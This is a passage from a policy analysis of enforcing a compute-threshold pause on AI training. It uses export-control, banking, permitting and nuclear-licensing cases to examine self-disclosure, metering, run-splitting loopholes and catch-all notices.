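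Inspectors give each site one of four grades. "Generally compliant" means minor slips, such as typing errors. A site is "not fully compliant" if it repeats minor errors, gets one of several shipments substantively wrong, or quotes the wrong licence while holding another that covers the export. A "non-compliant" site has made significant errors, such as shipping goods that its licence doesn't cover. The UK government reports these results for 2025:

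| Grade | First-time checks | Routine checks | Revisits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 26 (33%) | 82 (37%) | 38 (63%) |
| Generally compliant | 17 (22%) | 60 (27%) | 9 (15%) |
| Not fully compliant | 16 (21%) | 42 (19%) | 8 (13%) |
| Non-compliant | 19 (24%) | 40 (18%) | 5 (8%) |
| Total | 78 | 224 | 60 |

The unit carried out 383 checks in all, up from 270 in 2024, and the table accounts for 362 of them. It sent 66 warning letters to company directors and suspended a licence for two exporters that had repeated their breaches. The non-compliant sites had made five kinds of error:

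- exporting to a destination that the licence didn't cover
- exporting goods that the licence didn't cover
- exporting with no valid licence
- exporting without valid undertakings, such as a customer's signed promise about how it will use the goods
- exporting without a required approval from the Ministry of Defence

Only the first three are clearly misclassifications. The others are breaches of a condition, which an exporter can commit while using the right licence. The government doesn't say how many sites made each kind of error, and it doesn't separate OGEL users from other licence holders.

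The figures also don't measure how common errors are among all permit holders. In 2025 inspectors concentrated on priority sites, including some that nobody had inspected for years, and followed up intelligence about others, which probably raises the failure rate. The low rate on revisits is encouraging, but every revisited site had already failed once and been told what to fix, and some would have done better the second time by luck alone.

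Each year's numbers are small, so these figures combine 2023 to 2025. Inspectors graded 21% of first-time sites non-compliant (37 of 176), 20% of routine sites (108 of 551) and 8% of revisited sites (11 of 140). Experience alone doesn't seem to have helped much, but an inspection followed by a warning may have.

The same failure rate per site can also correspond to very different failure rates per shipment, depending on how many shipments each site makes. If each site makes 200 shipments, an error rate of one in 1,000 means that 18% of sites will make at least one mistake, but if each makes two, the error rate has to be nearly one in ten to give the same result. A large AI laboratory with 300 runs a year would be more like the site with 200 shipments, and a university group more like the site with two. A pause regulator might reasonably plan for one permit holder in five to break a condition,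 but it couldn't conclude that one run in five would be illegal.

### Reporting one's own mistake

Exporters report many violations themselves. Britain's tax and customs authority received 267 voluntary disclosures in 2025, about four times the number of sites that inspectors graded non-compliant. It responded to disclosures with 212 warning letters and closed 95 cases without action, for example because it found no offense. It also offered four settlements totaling about £4.3 million, an average of just over £1 million each, as an alternative to possible prosecution. These outcomes add up to more than 267, presumably because some cases began in earlier years.

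The American procedure is more formal. Suppose a company discovers that it shipped controlled sensors under a license exception that didn't cover the buyer. Under BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), it should notify the bureau as soon as possible, briefly describing what happened and naming a contact person. If the sensors are still on their way, it should telephone the bureau, because officials might be able to stop the delivery.

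The company then has 180 days to send a full account. BIS recommends that the company review its exports from the previous five years, since it gets no credit for violations it fails to disclose. The account should explain how the violation happened, identify everyone involved, and describe what the company has done to prevent another. A company official must certify that the account is true. Sending it late isn't a further violation, but the company can lose some or all of the credit for disclosing.

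If a company discloses a violation involving a $400,000 transaction and BIS decides that the case isn't egregious, the starting point for the fine is at most $200,000, half the transaction's value. Without the disclosure, it would be at most $400,000. Officials then adjust the figure for aggravating and mitigating factors, up to a legal maximum of twice the transaction's value or about $365,000 (in 2024), whichever is higher. A deliberate decision not to report a significant violation counts against the company. Before September 2024, the starting point in a disclosed, non-egregious case could not exceed $125,000, even for a $100 million transaction.

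BIS has a shorter process for minor errors, such as using the wrong license exception when another would have covered the shipment. According to its *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, companies can report these errors in a brief account, combine several into one quarterly submission, and expect a warning or no-action letter within 60 days.

Criminal prosecution is a separate risk. In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a policy of generally declining to prosecute companies that disclose a violation, cooperate fully and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Its national security prosecutors had previously promised such companies only a presumption in favor of a non-prosecution agreement, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*. The timing of disclosure matters under the new policy. Extreme Networks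 disclosed that it had sold networking equipment to a Russian weapons manufacturer when press coverage was imminent, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). The department still gave it a non-prosecution agreement, but made it pay about $976,000.

A company that cares only about money will disclose a violation if

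D < q × U

where D is the penalty after disclosure, U is the penalty if the government finds out by itself, and q is the chance that it does. If D is half the transaction's value and U is the full value, disclosure pays only when the chance of discovery is above 50%. If silence raises U to the maximum of twice the value, the chance must still be above 25%. Many hidden violations probably carry less risk than that. Companies disclose anyway, partly because D is often just a letter and partly because they fear prosecution.

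Companies could become less willing to disclose their violations. Exyte disclosed its violations to BIS and still paid $1.5 million, though the maximum was over $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that companies may prefer to deal with violations internally if the government penalizes disclosures more aggressively. A quicker procedure may not bring in more disclosures. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy* reported that, as of 2023, BIS had seen no material change in their number since it introduced the 60-day process.

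In fiscal 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative cases, with about $108 million in civil penalties. One company, Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the penalties, and the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000. These figures cover enforcement actions regardless of how BIS learned of the violations, so they don't show how often American exporters report themselves.

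### Misreading, neglect and concealment

Cadence makes software and hardware for designing chips. Between 2015 and 2020, its Chinese subsidiary sold or lent about $45 million worth of products to a customer called Central South CAD Center. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025), this was an alias for a Chinese military university on the Entity List, a list of organizations that exporters need a license to supply with specified items. The customer's recorded address didn't exist, but it closely matched one on the university's campus.

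Some of the subsidiary's employees knew who the customer was. Its head of sales told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive", according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. The subsidiary's employees also hid the connection from Cadence's compliance staff. Neglect made this concealment easier. Cadence had only one export control officer, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence’s $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks*, while some employees earned commissions for meeting sales targets. Separately, gaps in Cadence's systems let three other listed companies, including Huawei, keep downloading software, though they couldn't use most of it without keys that Cadence didn't send.

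Cadence's American lawyers discovered the connection in 2020 and stopped the sales. The company then agreed to transfer the contracts to a closely linked Chinese firm, and it didn't voluntarily disclose the violations to the Justice Department. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in civil and criminal penalties.

Applied Materials is a harder case to judge. In September 2020, BIS told the company that it needed a license to send certain chipmaking equipment to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The company applied for licenses, but it also moved the last stages of assembly and testing for SMIC's orders from Massachusetts to South Korea. Nearly all the parts had come from the United States, but the company's trade specialists reasoned that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the machines, so they would count as foreign-made and need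 no license. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) points out that this test comes from customs law and does not appear in the export regulations.

The company had applied for more than 1,100 export licenses, so inexperience doesn't explain the mistake. It had also set up automatic blocks on shipments to SMIC, but employees overrode them by hand whenever a shipment met the company's own checklist for substantial transformation.

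Applied Materials (2026) attributes the violations to a misunderstanding, and the BIS order uses the same word. But Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026) says BIS cited evidence of active evasion. Both accounts can be true, because the company feared losing SMIC's business to foreign competitors while it waited for licenses, which gave its specialists a strong reason to believe a reading that let the shipments continue. They could have described the plan to BIS and asked whether their reading was correct.

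Applied Materials paid about $252.5 million, the legal maximum and twice the value of the equipment. Cadence's civil penalty was also roughly twice the value of its sales and loans to the university. Relative to the value of the transactions, the penalty for a misreading was about as large as the penalty for concealment. The main difference was that Cadence also faced criminal charges.

Bosch is a clearer example of neglect. Two of its German subsidiaries supplied products for Huawei without the American licenses that a 2020 rule required. BIS found that Bosch's small compliance team lacked the expertise or resources to deal with the new rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Bosch disclosed the violations, paid about $36 million and avoided prosecution.

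The most useful evidence for an AI regulator would be a developer's reasoning at the time it classified a run. The regulator could require developers to submit a short explanation of the classification when they give notice. Officials could then correct an honest misreading of the rules early, and a developer that had lied would find it hard to claim later that it had misunderstood them.

### A run that goes over the limit

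Suppose a laboratory plans to train a language model with 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the draft agreement's 10²² threshold for permission. It uses 16 of its own H100s, outside any monitored facility. At 40% of peak speed, training should take about 14.5 days.

A crash forces the engineers to repeat two days of work. The model is still improving, so they also add a week's worth of data. The run ends after 23.5 days, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A month later, an engineer multiplies the chips' running time by their speed and realizes that training passed the threshold on day 18.

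The engineers changed the plan and forgot to recalculate, so this was neglect rather than a misreading of the rule. If someone had noticed the mistake on day 18 and told the others to keep quiet, it would have been concealment.

The laboratory should stop using the model and notify the regulator within a day or two. The first notice should give the planned and actual FLOP, the dates, the location of every copy, and the names of anyone outside the laboratory who has access. A full account could follow within 30 days, since BIS's 180 days would be too long for a model that people can copy in minutes. The account should include the code, a description of the data, the computing logs, the results of ability tests, and the cause of the overrun. The laboratory should also recalculate the FLOP of every earlier run it estimated at more than about 6 × 10²¹, because an error of the same proportion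 would have taken those runs over the threshold too.

A pause law would have to make such a report safe, because no sensible lawyer would let a client report an overrun while the law presumed, as the draft agreement would, that the client was trying to build superintelligence. The law could drop that presumption if the developer reports the overrun promptly, before officials or journalists are about to expose it. A fine tied to the value of the transaction, as in export control, would make little sense here because the whole run would cost only about $27,000 at $3 per H100-hour. The chance of discovery on the laboratory's own premises might be only 5%, in which case, by the formula above, the developer would gain from disclosure only if it cut the penalty by at least 95%.

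Export control offers a starting point for dealing with the model. A company that knows of a violation may not use, store, transfer or repair the goods without BIS's permission, but it may return them to the United States if it notifies BIS. A laboratory could do something roughly similar with a trained model by going back to an earlier checkpoint. If its engineers saved one each day, it could keep the last one from before the run crossed the threshold and delete everything after it. It would lose about five and a half days of training, worth about $6,000.

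Officials could instead review the finished model and let the laboratory keep it if they would have approved the run. But if they usually said yes, developers would learn to treat the threshold as flexible. Going back to the checkpoint removes most of the benefit of the overrun without a fine. Letting the laboratory keep the finished model would be more reasonable if the run fit a published class, such as weather models. The laboratory's mistake would then be failing to register, much like using the wrong license exception when another was available.

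None of this would help if the laboratory had already published the model, because officials couldn't retrieve the copies. They could only ask websites to remove it, test what it can do and warn other developers about the error. In this case the harm would probably be small, since models of about this size have so far seemed harmless. The consequences might be much worse if the same proportional error took a run near the draft's ban from 8 × 10²³ to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because disclosure is a safeguard only while someone can still act on it, a regulator could require a final FLOP count before any copy of a model leaves the laboratory. In the example, that count would have revealed the overrun a month earlier.

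### Preventing the mistake

A developer that isn't sure how a rule applies could ask the regulator for an advance classification ruling, a binding answer based on the facts the developer supplies. If Applied Materials had asked BIS about the Korean plan, a ruling could have prevented all 56 violations. The regulator could publish its rulings with trade secrets removed, so that other developers could use them.

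Issuing rulings takes staff, though. BIS's Office of Exporter Services answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, nearly 5,000 more than the year before. Yet CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* says that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. Raising penalties without offering more help would mostly frighten developers that were already trying to comply. A ruling also wouldn't have helped the laboratory in the example, which understood the rule.

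A safety margin would reduce the risk of exceeding the limit by mistake. Suppose that final FLOP counts vary around developers' estimates with a typical error of about 20%. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), a run estimated at 8 × 10²¹ FLOP has about a 13% chance of passing the 10²² limit. To cut that chance to 1%, the developer would have to plan for no more than 6.3 × 10²¹. The 20% figure is invented, but a regulator could measure the real one by comparing estimates with final counts. Developers who kept to this margin, however, would give up more than a third of the computation the rule allows.

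Automatic metering avoids that loss by counting computation as it happens. A meter could warn the engineers at 80% of the limit and pause the run at 100%. It would need to measure how fast the chips compute as well as how long they run. If it counted them as always running at peak speed, it would stop the laboratory's 16 H100s after about a week, when they had done only 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Remedy | Misread rule | Miscalculated run | Concealed run |
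|---|---|---|---|
| Advance ruling | Prevents it if the developer asks | No effect | No effect |
| Safety margin | No effect | Usually prevents it | No effect |
| Automatic metering | No effect | Prevents it on metered chips | Makes it harder on metered chips |

The export cases show two ways a meter could fail. Applied Materials' employees could switch off the company's blocks, so overriding a meter should require the regulator's approval or at least alert the regulator immediately. Cadence's controls didn't cover every way customers could get its software, and a meter that missed some of a laboratory's chips would have the same weakness. A regulator could let developers on metered chips plan up to the limit and require everyone else to keep the safety margin, which would give small laboratories a reason to rent metered chips instead of buying their own.

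## Splitting runs and designing to the threshold

A meter that stops a run at 10²² FLOP can't stop the developer from starting a second run the next day. A developer that does this has deliberately arranged its work to fit the rule, whereas the laboratory that forgot to recalculate made an honest mistake.

People exploit class rules by dividing one activity into pieces that are each allowed, redesigning it to fall just under a limit, or relabeling its purpose so that it seems to belong to an allowed class. Redesigning is usually legal, and sometimes it is what the rule was meant to encourage. Dividing is legal unless the rule says how to add the pieces together. Relabeling usually requires a false statement, so the hard part is detecting it.

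### Deposits and pipelines

American banks must report cash deposits and withdrawals of more than $10,000. A bank has to add up a customer's cash deposits for each business day, so two deposits of $6,000 on a Monday trigger a report. Someone could still deposit $6,000 on Monday and $6,000 on Tuesday, so Congress made it a crime, known as structuring, to break up transactions to avoid the report. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House, pleaded guilty to structuring in 2015. After his bank asked about several $50,000 withdrawals, he had taken out $952,000 in at least 106 withdrawals of less than $10,000 each.

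The daily total is easy to calculate, but the crime depends on the customer's motive, and people have innocent reasons for making small deposits. Carole Hinders ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and regularly deposited less than $10,000. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized almost $33,000 from her account. It never charged her with a crime and later returned the money. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that about nine in ten of the structuring seizures it sampled involved legally earned money. Congress has since barred the IRS from seizing money for structuring unless the money came from a crime or the owner was trying to hide one.

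Pipeline companies don't need to hide that their projects are split, because the permitting rule itself splits them. A general permit from the Army Corps of Engineers has allowed pipeline crossings that each destroy no more than half an acre of wetland or stream, and the Corps treats each crossing of a separate body of water as its own project. It approved the Flanagan South oil pipeline, which runs almost 600 miles from Illinois to Oklahoma, as nearly 2,000 separate crossings. At half an acre per crossing, the permit could in theory have allowed the loss of almost 1,000 acres, though a buried pipeline usually causes little permanent loss. Environmentalists sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the approvals in 2015.

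A pause law would have to define carefully what counts as one training run, because whether splitting an activity is allowed depends on how the rules define a single activity. Dividing bank deposits to avoid reporting requirements can lead to prison, but a company can get a permit for a pipeline by dividing it into smaller projects.

### Chips built to the limit

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licenses to export AI chips to China if the chips reached both of two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for the speed of a chip's links to other chips. The computing score was trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia kept the computing speed of its two best chips, slowed their links, and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800.

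| Chip | Computing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | License needed under 2022 rule (score of 4,800 and links of 600) | License needed under 2023 rule (score of 4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia did not break the law. BIS had assumed that slow links between chips would make them much less useful for training large models, but Nvidia's customers found ways to work around the slow links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Scher and colleagues' count.

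In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links and required licenses based on the computing score. It also added a limit on computing speed per square millimeter of chip, partly to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several smaller ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 that was another of the new rule's limits. The H20 had fast links and a lot of memory, which make a chip good at running finished models.

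BIS took a year to respond to the A800, and it couldn't recall the chips already in China. A pause regulator would have the same problem with copied models. Raising or lowering the threshold would also do little if developers were exploiting something it didn't measure.

The hardware rule in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues guards against this. A group of chips needs monitoring if it exceeds 16 H100s in computing speed or memory. If the rule limited only speed, an owner could keep 106 H20s in an unmonitored building. But the rule also limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes, and each H20 has 96 gigabytes, so the owner could keep only 13.

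### Two small orders under a false purpose

Radioactive materials are used in medicine and industry, but someone could also scatter them with explosives in a "dirty bomb". Regulators rank quantities from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. A category 3 quantity is between one and ten times the amount that could permanently injure a person, and category 2 starts at ten times. GAO investigators tested whether a buyer with no real business could accumulate a category 2 quantity through smaller purchases.

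GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a test in which the agency set up three fictitious companies and rented an empty space for each. Each company applied for a license to own a radioactive source just below category 2. Two failed because visiting officials asked searching questions. In the third case, the official accepted the company's assurances, although GAO had done nothing to make the site look like a working business.

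The third company asked a supplier for a source containing 16 curies of americium and beryllium, just under the Category 2 threshold of about 16.2 curies for this material. The investigators then altered the license to show a different manufacturer and model, and ordered another 16 curies from a second supplier. Both suppliers gave quotes and were ready to deliver, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. GAO stopped there, having shown that it could get 32 curies.

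In a later test, described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators used forged licenses to buy category 3 quantities of radioactive material from two suppliers, then refused the deliveries so that the material went back. The NRC reported that a third order failed because someone recognized the license as a fake.

Neither supplier in these tests could see what the other had sold. The national tracking system covers sources in categories 1 and 2 but not category 3, so no official was adding up the smaller sources either. In 2016, GAO recommended tracking them. According to the NRC, GAO also proposed in 2019 that extra security be required at any facility whose category 3 sources add up to a higher category. The NRC's commissioners split 2–2 on a draft rule in March 2024, and two years later the agency still hadn't changed its position.

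Adding up the purchases more carefully wouldn't have been enough, because the investigators also used altered or forged licenses. A supplier could have discovered this by calling the regulator. The specimen authorization for weather models has a similar weakness. It requires a developer to give its registration number to the inspectors at each data center, but inspectors at two data centers would need a shared record to notice that one developer was using both.

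### A run in 101 pieces

The draft agreement allows runs below 10²² FLOP without approval and bans runs above 10²⁴. About 101 runs of 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP would use as much computation as one run of 10²⁴.

The result of those runs depends on how the developer connects them. If each run starts from scratch, the developer gets 101 small models, and having many doesn't make any one much more capable. If each run continues from the previous run's final checkpoint, the last model is essentially what a single 10²⁴ FLOP run would have produced. Developers can also merge the parameters of separately trained models or train one model on another's answers, but chaining checkpoints is the most straightforward way around a per-run limit.

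A chain takes time because each run has to wait for the one before. A developer with 101 separate clusters couldn't finish it any faster than a developer with one. This makes the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities more useful than it first appears:

| Chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s at full theoretical speed | 7.3 days | 2 years |
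| 16 H100s at 40% of that speed | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 H100s at 40% of that speed | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues give the figures in the first row, but they assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their top speed. The result is the same because an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic.

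The last row shows the more serious problem. A developer with 1,000 H100s in a monitored facility could finish the chain in a month, in runs of about seven hours each. Article IV of the draft lets it carry out each run without oversight or approval. Inspectors monitoring the chips might well notice that the developer had been training the same model for weeks, but they would need a rule that let them treat those runs as one.

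The draft already has such a rule for hardware in Article V, which forbids breaking up a cluster or moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring. Articles II, IV and V have no equivalent for runs. The definition of a training run includes large-scale hyperparameter searches, in which a developer tries many combinations of settings, so its drafters may have meant officials to count all the trials in a search together. But the definition doesn't say when two runs on the same model count as one.

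### What a FLOP count leaves out

A developer doesn't need 101 runs if it can get more capability out of one. Planning a run of 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the threshold, isn't suspicious. A regulator should expect many runs of about that size and shouldn't punish developers for them. It should worry about uncounted work that makes the model more capable.

Suppose, for example, that a model generates 100 practice answers, and the developer keeps the best 10 and trains a model of the same size on them. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer reports 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for training alone, the total including generation is about 4.3 × 10²². The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) would count the compute used to generate all 100 answers if the data isn't public. The draft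 agreement defines a training run as computation that optimizes a model's parameters, which seems to exclude the compute used to generate the answers.

Imprecise estimates could also let developers exceed the limit. The European Commission accepts a figure that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. That is reasonable for deciding who has to file reports, but under a pause, a developer that estimated 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP might use almost 1.3 × 10²². A regulator could compare the top of the developer's range with the limit, so that developers with less precise estimates would have to plan smaller runs.

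Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend separate thresholds for computation and spending, with a project regulated if it crosses either one. A developer can pay people to write training data, which is expensive but needs no computation, or generate it with a model, which is cheaper but uses computation, so reducing one tends to increase the other. A run just under 10²² FLOP costs about $21,000 in computing. If the developer had also paid experts $5 million to write examples for it, a spending threshold would bring the run to officials' attention. That threshold would also catch some harmless projects with expensive data, such as a hospital's collection of carefully labeled scans.

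### Relabeling a run

One of GAO's applications from an empty office succeeded because an official believed what the applicant said about its business. A developer could mislead an official in the same way by describing a coding model as a tool for hospitals, or ordinary reinforcement learning as safety research.

The European guidelines rely less on what developers say and more on what a model can produce and how many kinds of task it does well. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't count, because it can't do any of these. A model that turns speech into text doesn't count either, if transcription is the only task it does well.

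Inspectors could check the weather model's outputs before training. The transcription model would be harder to check. It produces text, so officials would have to test it to learn whether it could do anything else. A general authorization should exclude a run if its declared purpose is dangerous, such as designing viruses, but a harmless declared purpose should never be enough to include a run, because the developer's statement doesn't prove what the model is for.

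### Adding up by model

The most direct answer to the chain of 101 runs is to add up all the training behind the final model. The European Union needed a rule like this for its AI Act, which doesn't license training but places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers would have an obvious reason to restart their count if that let them avoid those duties.

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its first large pre-training run. Everything the same developer does to the model afterward, or pays someone else to do, counts as part of the same model. A developer that merges several models counts the training of each. A pause regulator that adopted this rule would treat the 101 runs as one run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

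The guidelines don't count the computation used to train a teacher model for distillation, or the computation used for exploratory research and failed experiments. Casper and colleagues call the exclusion of teacher models a loophole, and warn that standards that don't close it may be of little use. They point out that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of its more powerful R1, and that V3's widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the cost of training R1. They credited an earlier draft of the guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version doesn't count them.

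A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. That company becomes responsible for a new model only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original took. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission deliberately set this bar high, so most fine-tuning won't bring a company under the rules.

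A threshold of one-third of the original training compute would be far too high under a pause. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so another company could add 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP before reaching the threshold. That is 13 times the draft agreement's limit on post-training.

The test also allows growth by steps. Suppose a model starts at 10²² FLOP and passes from company to company, each adding almost a third of the total so far. After k companies, the total is close to

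10²² × (4/3)ᵏ

The total passes 10²⁴ FLOP at the 17th company, although no company's modification is large enough to count. If just one company adds 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model that another trained with 9 × 10²⁴, the total is above the European threshold, but neither company has used enough to trigger the extra duties. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the Commission's draft would have caught this by adding the second company's computation to the first's if the second company knew the total or could reasonably be expected to know it. The final section on modified models doesn't include that test.

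If the compute from every training run on a model were added together, a student who fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B for an afternoon would exceed the draft agreement's ban threshold, because the model took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft avoids this with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, but that limit applies to each run. Ten runs of 9.9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model would each stay below the limit, though their total would be almost ten times as large.

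A better rule would count all training since the pause began, whoever did it, and require the total to be passed on with the model. A company that downloaded the model would then know how much of the allowance was left. If earlier owners had used all of it, the company could go back to an earlier version or apply for an individual license. The harder problem is that public records of how models were made are often unreliable, as Casper and colleagues note, so some totals would be wrong from the start.

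### Adding up by developer and year

A regulator could instead give each developer an annual allowance, as the AI Diffusion Rule did for chip buyers. Its exception for small orders let a buyer in most countries receive chips with a combined computing score of up to 26.9 million per calendar year without the supplier needing a license. That equals 1,700 H100s, which score 15,824 each. BIS never enforced the cap.

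Those 1,700 chips would be a small order for a cloud company in normal times, but not under a pause. Running at 40% of peak speed for a year, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 20 times the threshold above which the draft agreement bans training runs. A cap on chips therefore can't replace a cap on training.

An annual allowance for training would catch a developer that distilled one of its own models into another, because both training runs would count, but it would miss two developers that took turns training one model. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, which helps only if the companies have put their agreement in writing. To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then downloading it so that the earlier training goes uncounted, Casper and colleagues would also count anything the developer had released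 openly within about six months before starting a new project.

An allowance that resets each calendar year also leaves a gap. A developer could use one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January, fitting two years' training into two months. Applying the limit to any 12-month period would close the gap.

Annual allowances are hardest on large institutions that do many unrelated things. If a university has 200 research groups and each uses 10²¹ FLOP a year to train models, the total is 2 × 10²³ FLOP, even though no group comes near the threshold for requiring permission. A laboratory that ran 16 H100s all year would reach the same total. Google DeepMind's 2,000 autoencoders for Gemma took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP to train, although they can only describe another model's activations.

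Inspectors would also have to know which computation to count. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that the same chips could carry out one training run, carry out several small ones, or serve a finished model. Inspectors couldn't tell these uses apart from a record of how much computation the chips performed. If they counted all chip-hours, a company that served millions of customers would use up its training allowance without training anything.

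### Adding up by common purpose

The third possibility is to add together all runs that are part of one plan, whoever carries them out and however long they take. This comes closest to what people mean by splitting. It could cover the two companies that take turns, the company that waits for January, and the developer that trains a teacher only to distill it.

It also requires officials to prove a plan. The structuring cases show how easily officials can mistake a habit for a plan, and a determined developer could describe each part of its plan differently. An older test from wetlands regulation would help. For housing built in phases, the Army Corps of Engineers asks whether each phase would be worth building without the others. A regulator could ask the same about a training run. Nobody would choose to stop training a model at the 37th of 101 checkpoints, so that run makes sense only as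 part of a longer one, but an autoencoder for a single layer of Gemma is useful by itself.

Without that test, a common-purpose rule would penalize cooperation. Eleven weather services might share code and compare results while each trained its own model with 5 × 10²² FLOP. They all want better forecasts, and their combined 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP would be more than five times the limit in the specimen authorization, but each service would want its model even if the other ten abandoned theirs.

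The table applies the three rules to six cases. The rule by model follows the European guidelines in leaving out teacher models, but it counts training by every company. The common-purpose rule includes the test of whether each run would be worth doing alone. Officials should add the runs together in the first three cases but not in the last three.

| Case | By model | By developer and year | By common purpose |
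|---|---|---|---|
| One developer trains one model in 101 consecutive runs | Added | Added | Added |
| Two companies take turns training one model | Added | Not added | Added, if officials can prove the plan |
| One developer trains a teacher, then distills it | Not added | Added | Added, if officials can prove the plan |
| A project trains 2,000 autoencoders | Not added | Added | Not added |
| A university's 200 groups train unrelated models | Not added | Added | Not added |
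| Eleven weather services share methods | Not added | Not added | Not added |

The common-purpose test gives the right answer in every case, but in two of them officials would need evidence they may not have. Adding up training by model gives one wrong answer but requires little judgment, since inspectors can compare digital fingerprints to see which checkpoint a run started from. It would be the best rule for setting the limit on a class. The regulator could correct the error by also counting the training of any teacher model that the developer, or a company working with it, had trained since the pause began. Older public models would have to be excluded, because almost any new model may have learned something from their outputs.

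Using the annual total produces the most errors, so it shouldn't determine whether a run is legal. Officials could still use it to decide which developers to examine. A developer whose unlicensed runs passed 10²³ FLOP within 12 months might have to submit a list of them, with the starting model and purpose of each. The university could submit a spreadsheet from its computing center. A developer with 101 consecutive runs on one model would have to disclose them or file a false report.

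Penalties should also differ. A developer that openly splits a run under a rule that doesn't forbid it has found a mistake in the rule, which the regulator should correct. If the rule does add the runs together, the simplest remedy is to stop the chain of runs at the last checkpoint below the limit and make the developer apply for a license to continue. Criminal charges make sense for false labels and forged records, where officials can prove a lie without guessing at a motive.

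## Notices that pull an authorized run into individual review

Officials may discover a false label halfway through a run, or find a dangerous ability in a run whose label was true. They then need a way to stop that run without withdrawing permission from every other developer in the class. Export officials have a similar power over individual sales. They can send an exporter a catch-all notice, which requires a license for a sale that normally needs none. The name comes from catch-all controls, the rules that let governments stop goods that appear on no control list.

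These rules usually let officials send a notice based on what they know, and require exporters to act on their own knowledge even without a notice.

### The American, European and British versions

The American version is called an "is informed" notice. One BIS regulation, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, lets the agency require a license for sales to a particular buyer if it sees an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will end up in, for example, a Chinese supercomputer. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can notify a company individually. The notice can be oral if a written one follows within two working days. BIS can also bind everyone by publishing the requirement in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

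A letter binds only the company or university that receives it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), the letter states which items or activities need a license, how BIS will judge applications and how to apply. Ignoring it carries the same penalties as any other unlicensed export. BIS can also send a milder "red flag" letter to warn a company that a customer has probably passed on earlier purchases illegally. The company must resolve that doubt or apply for a license before it sells to the customer again.

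Exporters who receive no letter still need a license if they know their goods will be put to a prohibited use. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts.

In the European Union, national authorities send the notices. Under Article 4 of the dual-use regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), an exporter needs a license for unlisted goods once its national authority has told it that they "are or may be intended" for certain uses. These include weapons of mass destruction, missiles that could carry them, and military uses in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that is aware of such a use must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a license. Member states may also require a license whenever the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. A later notice in the Official Journal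 of the European Union (2026) lists the national measures.

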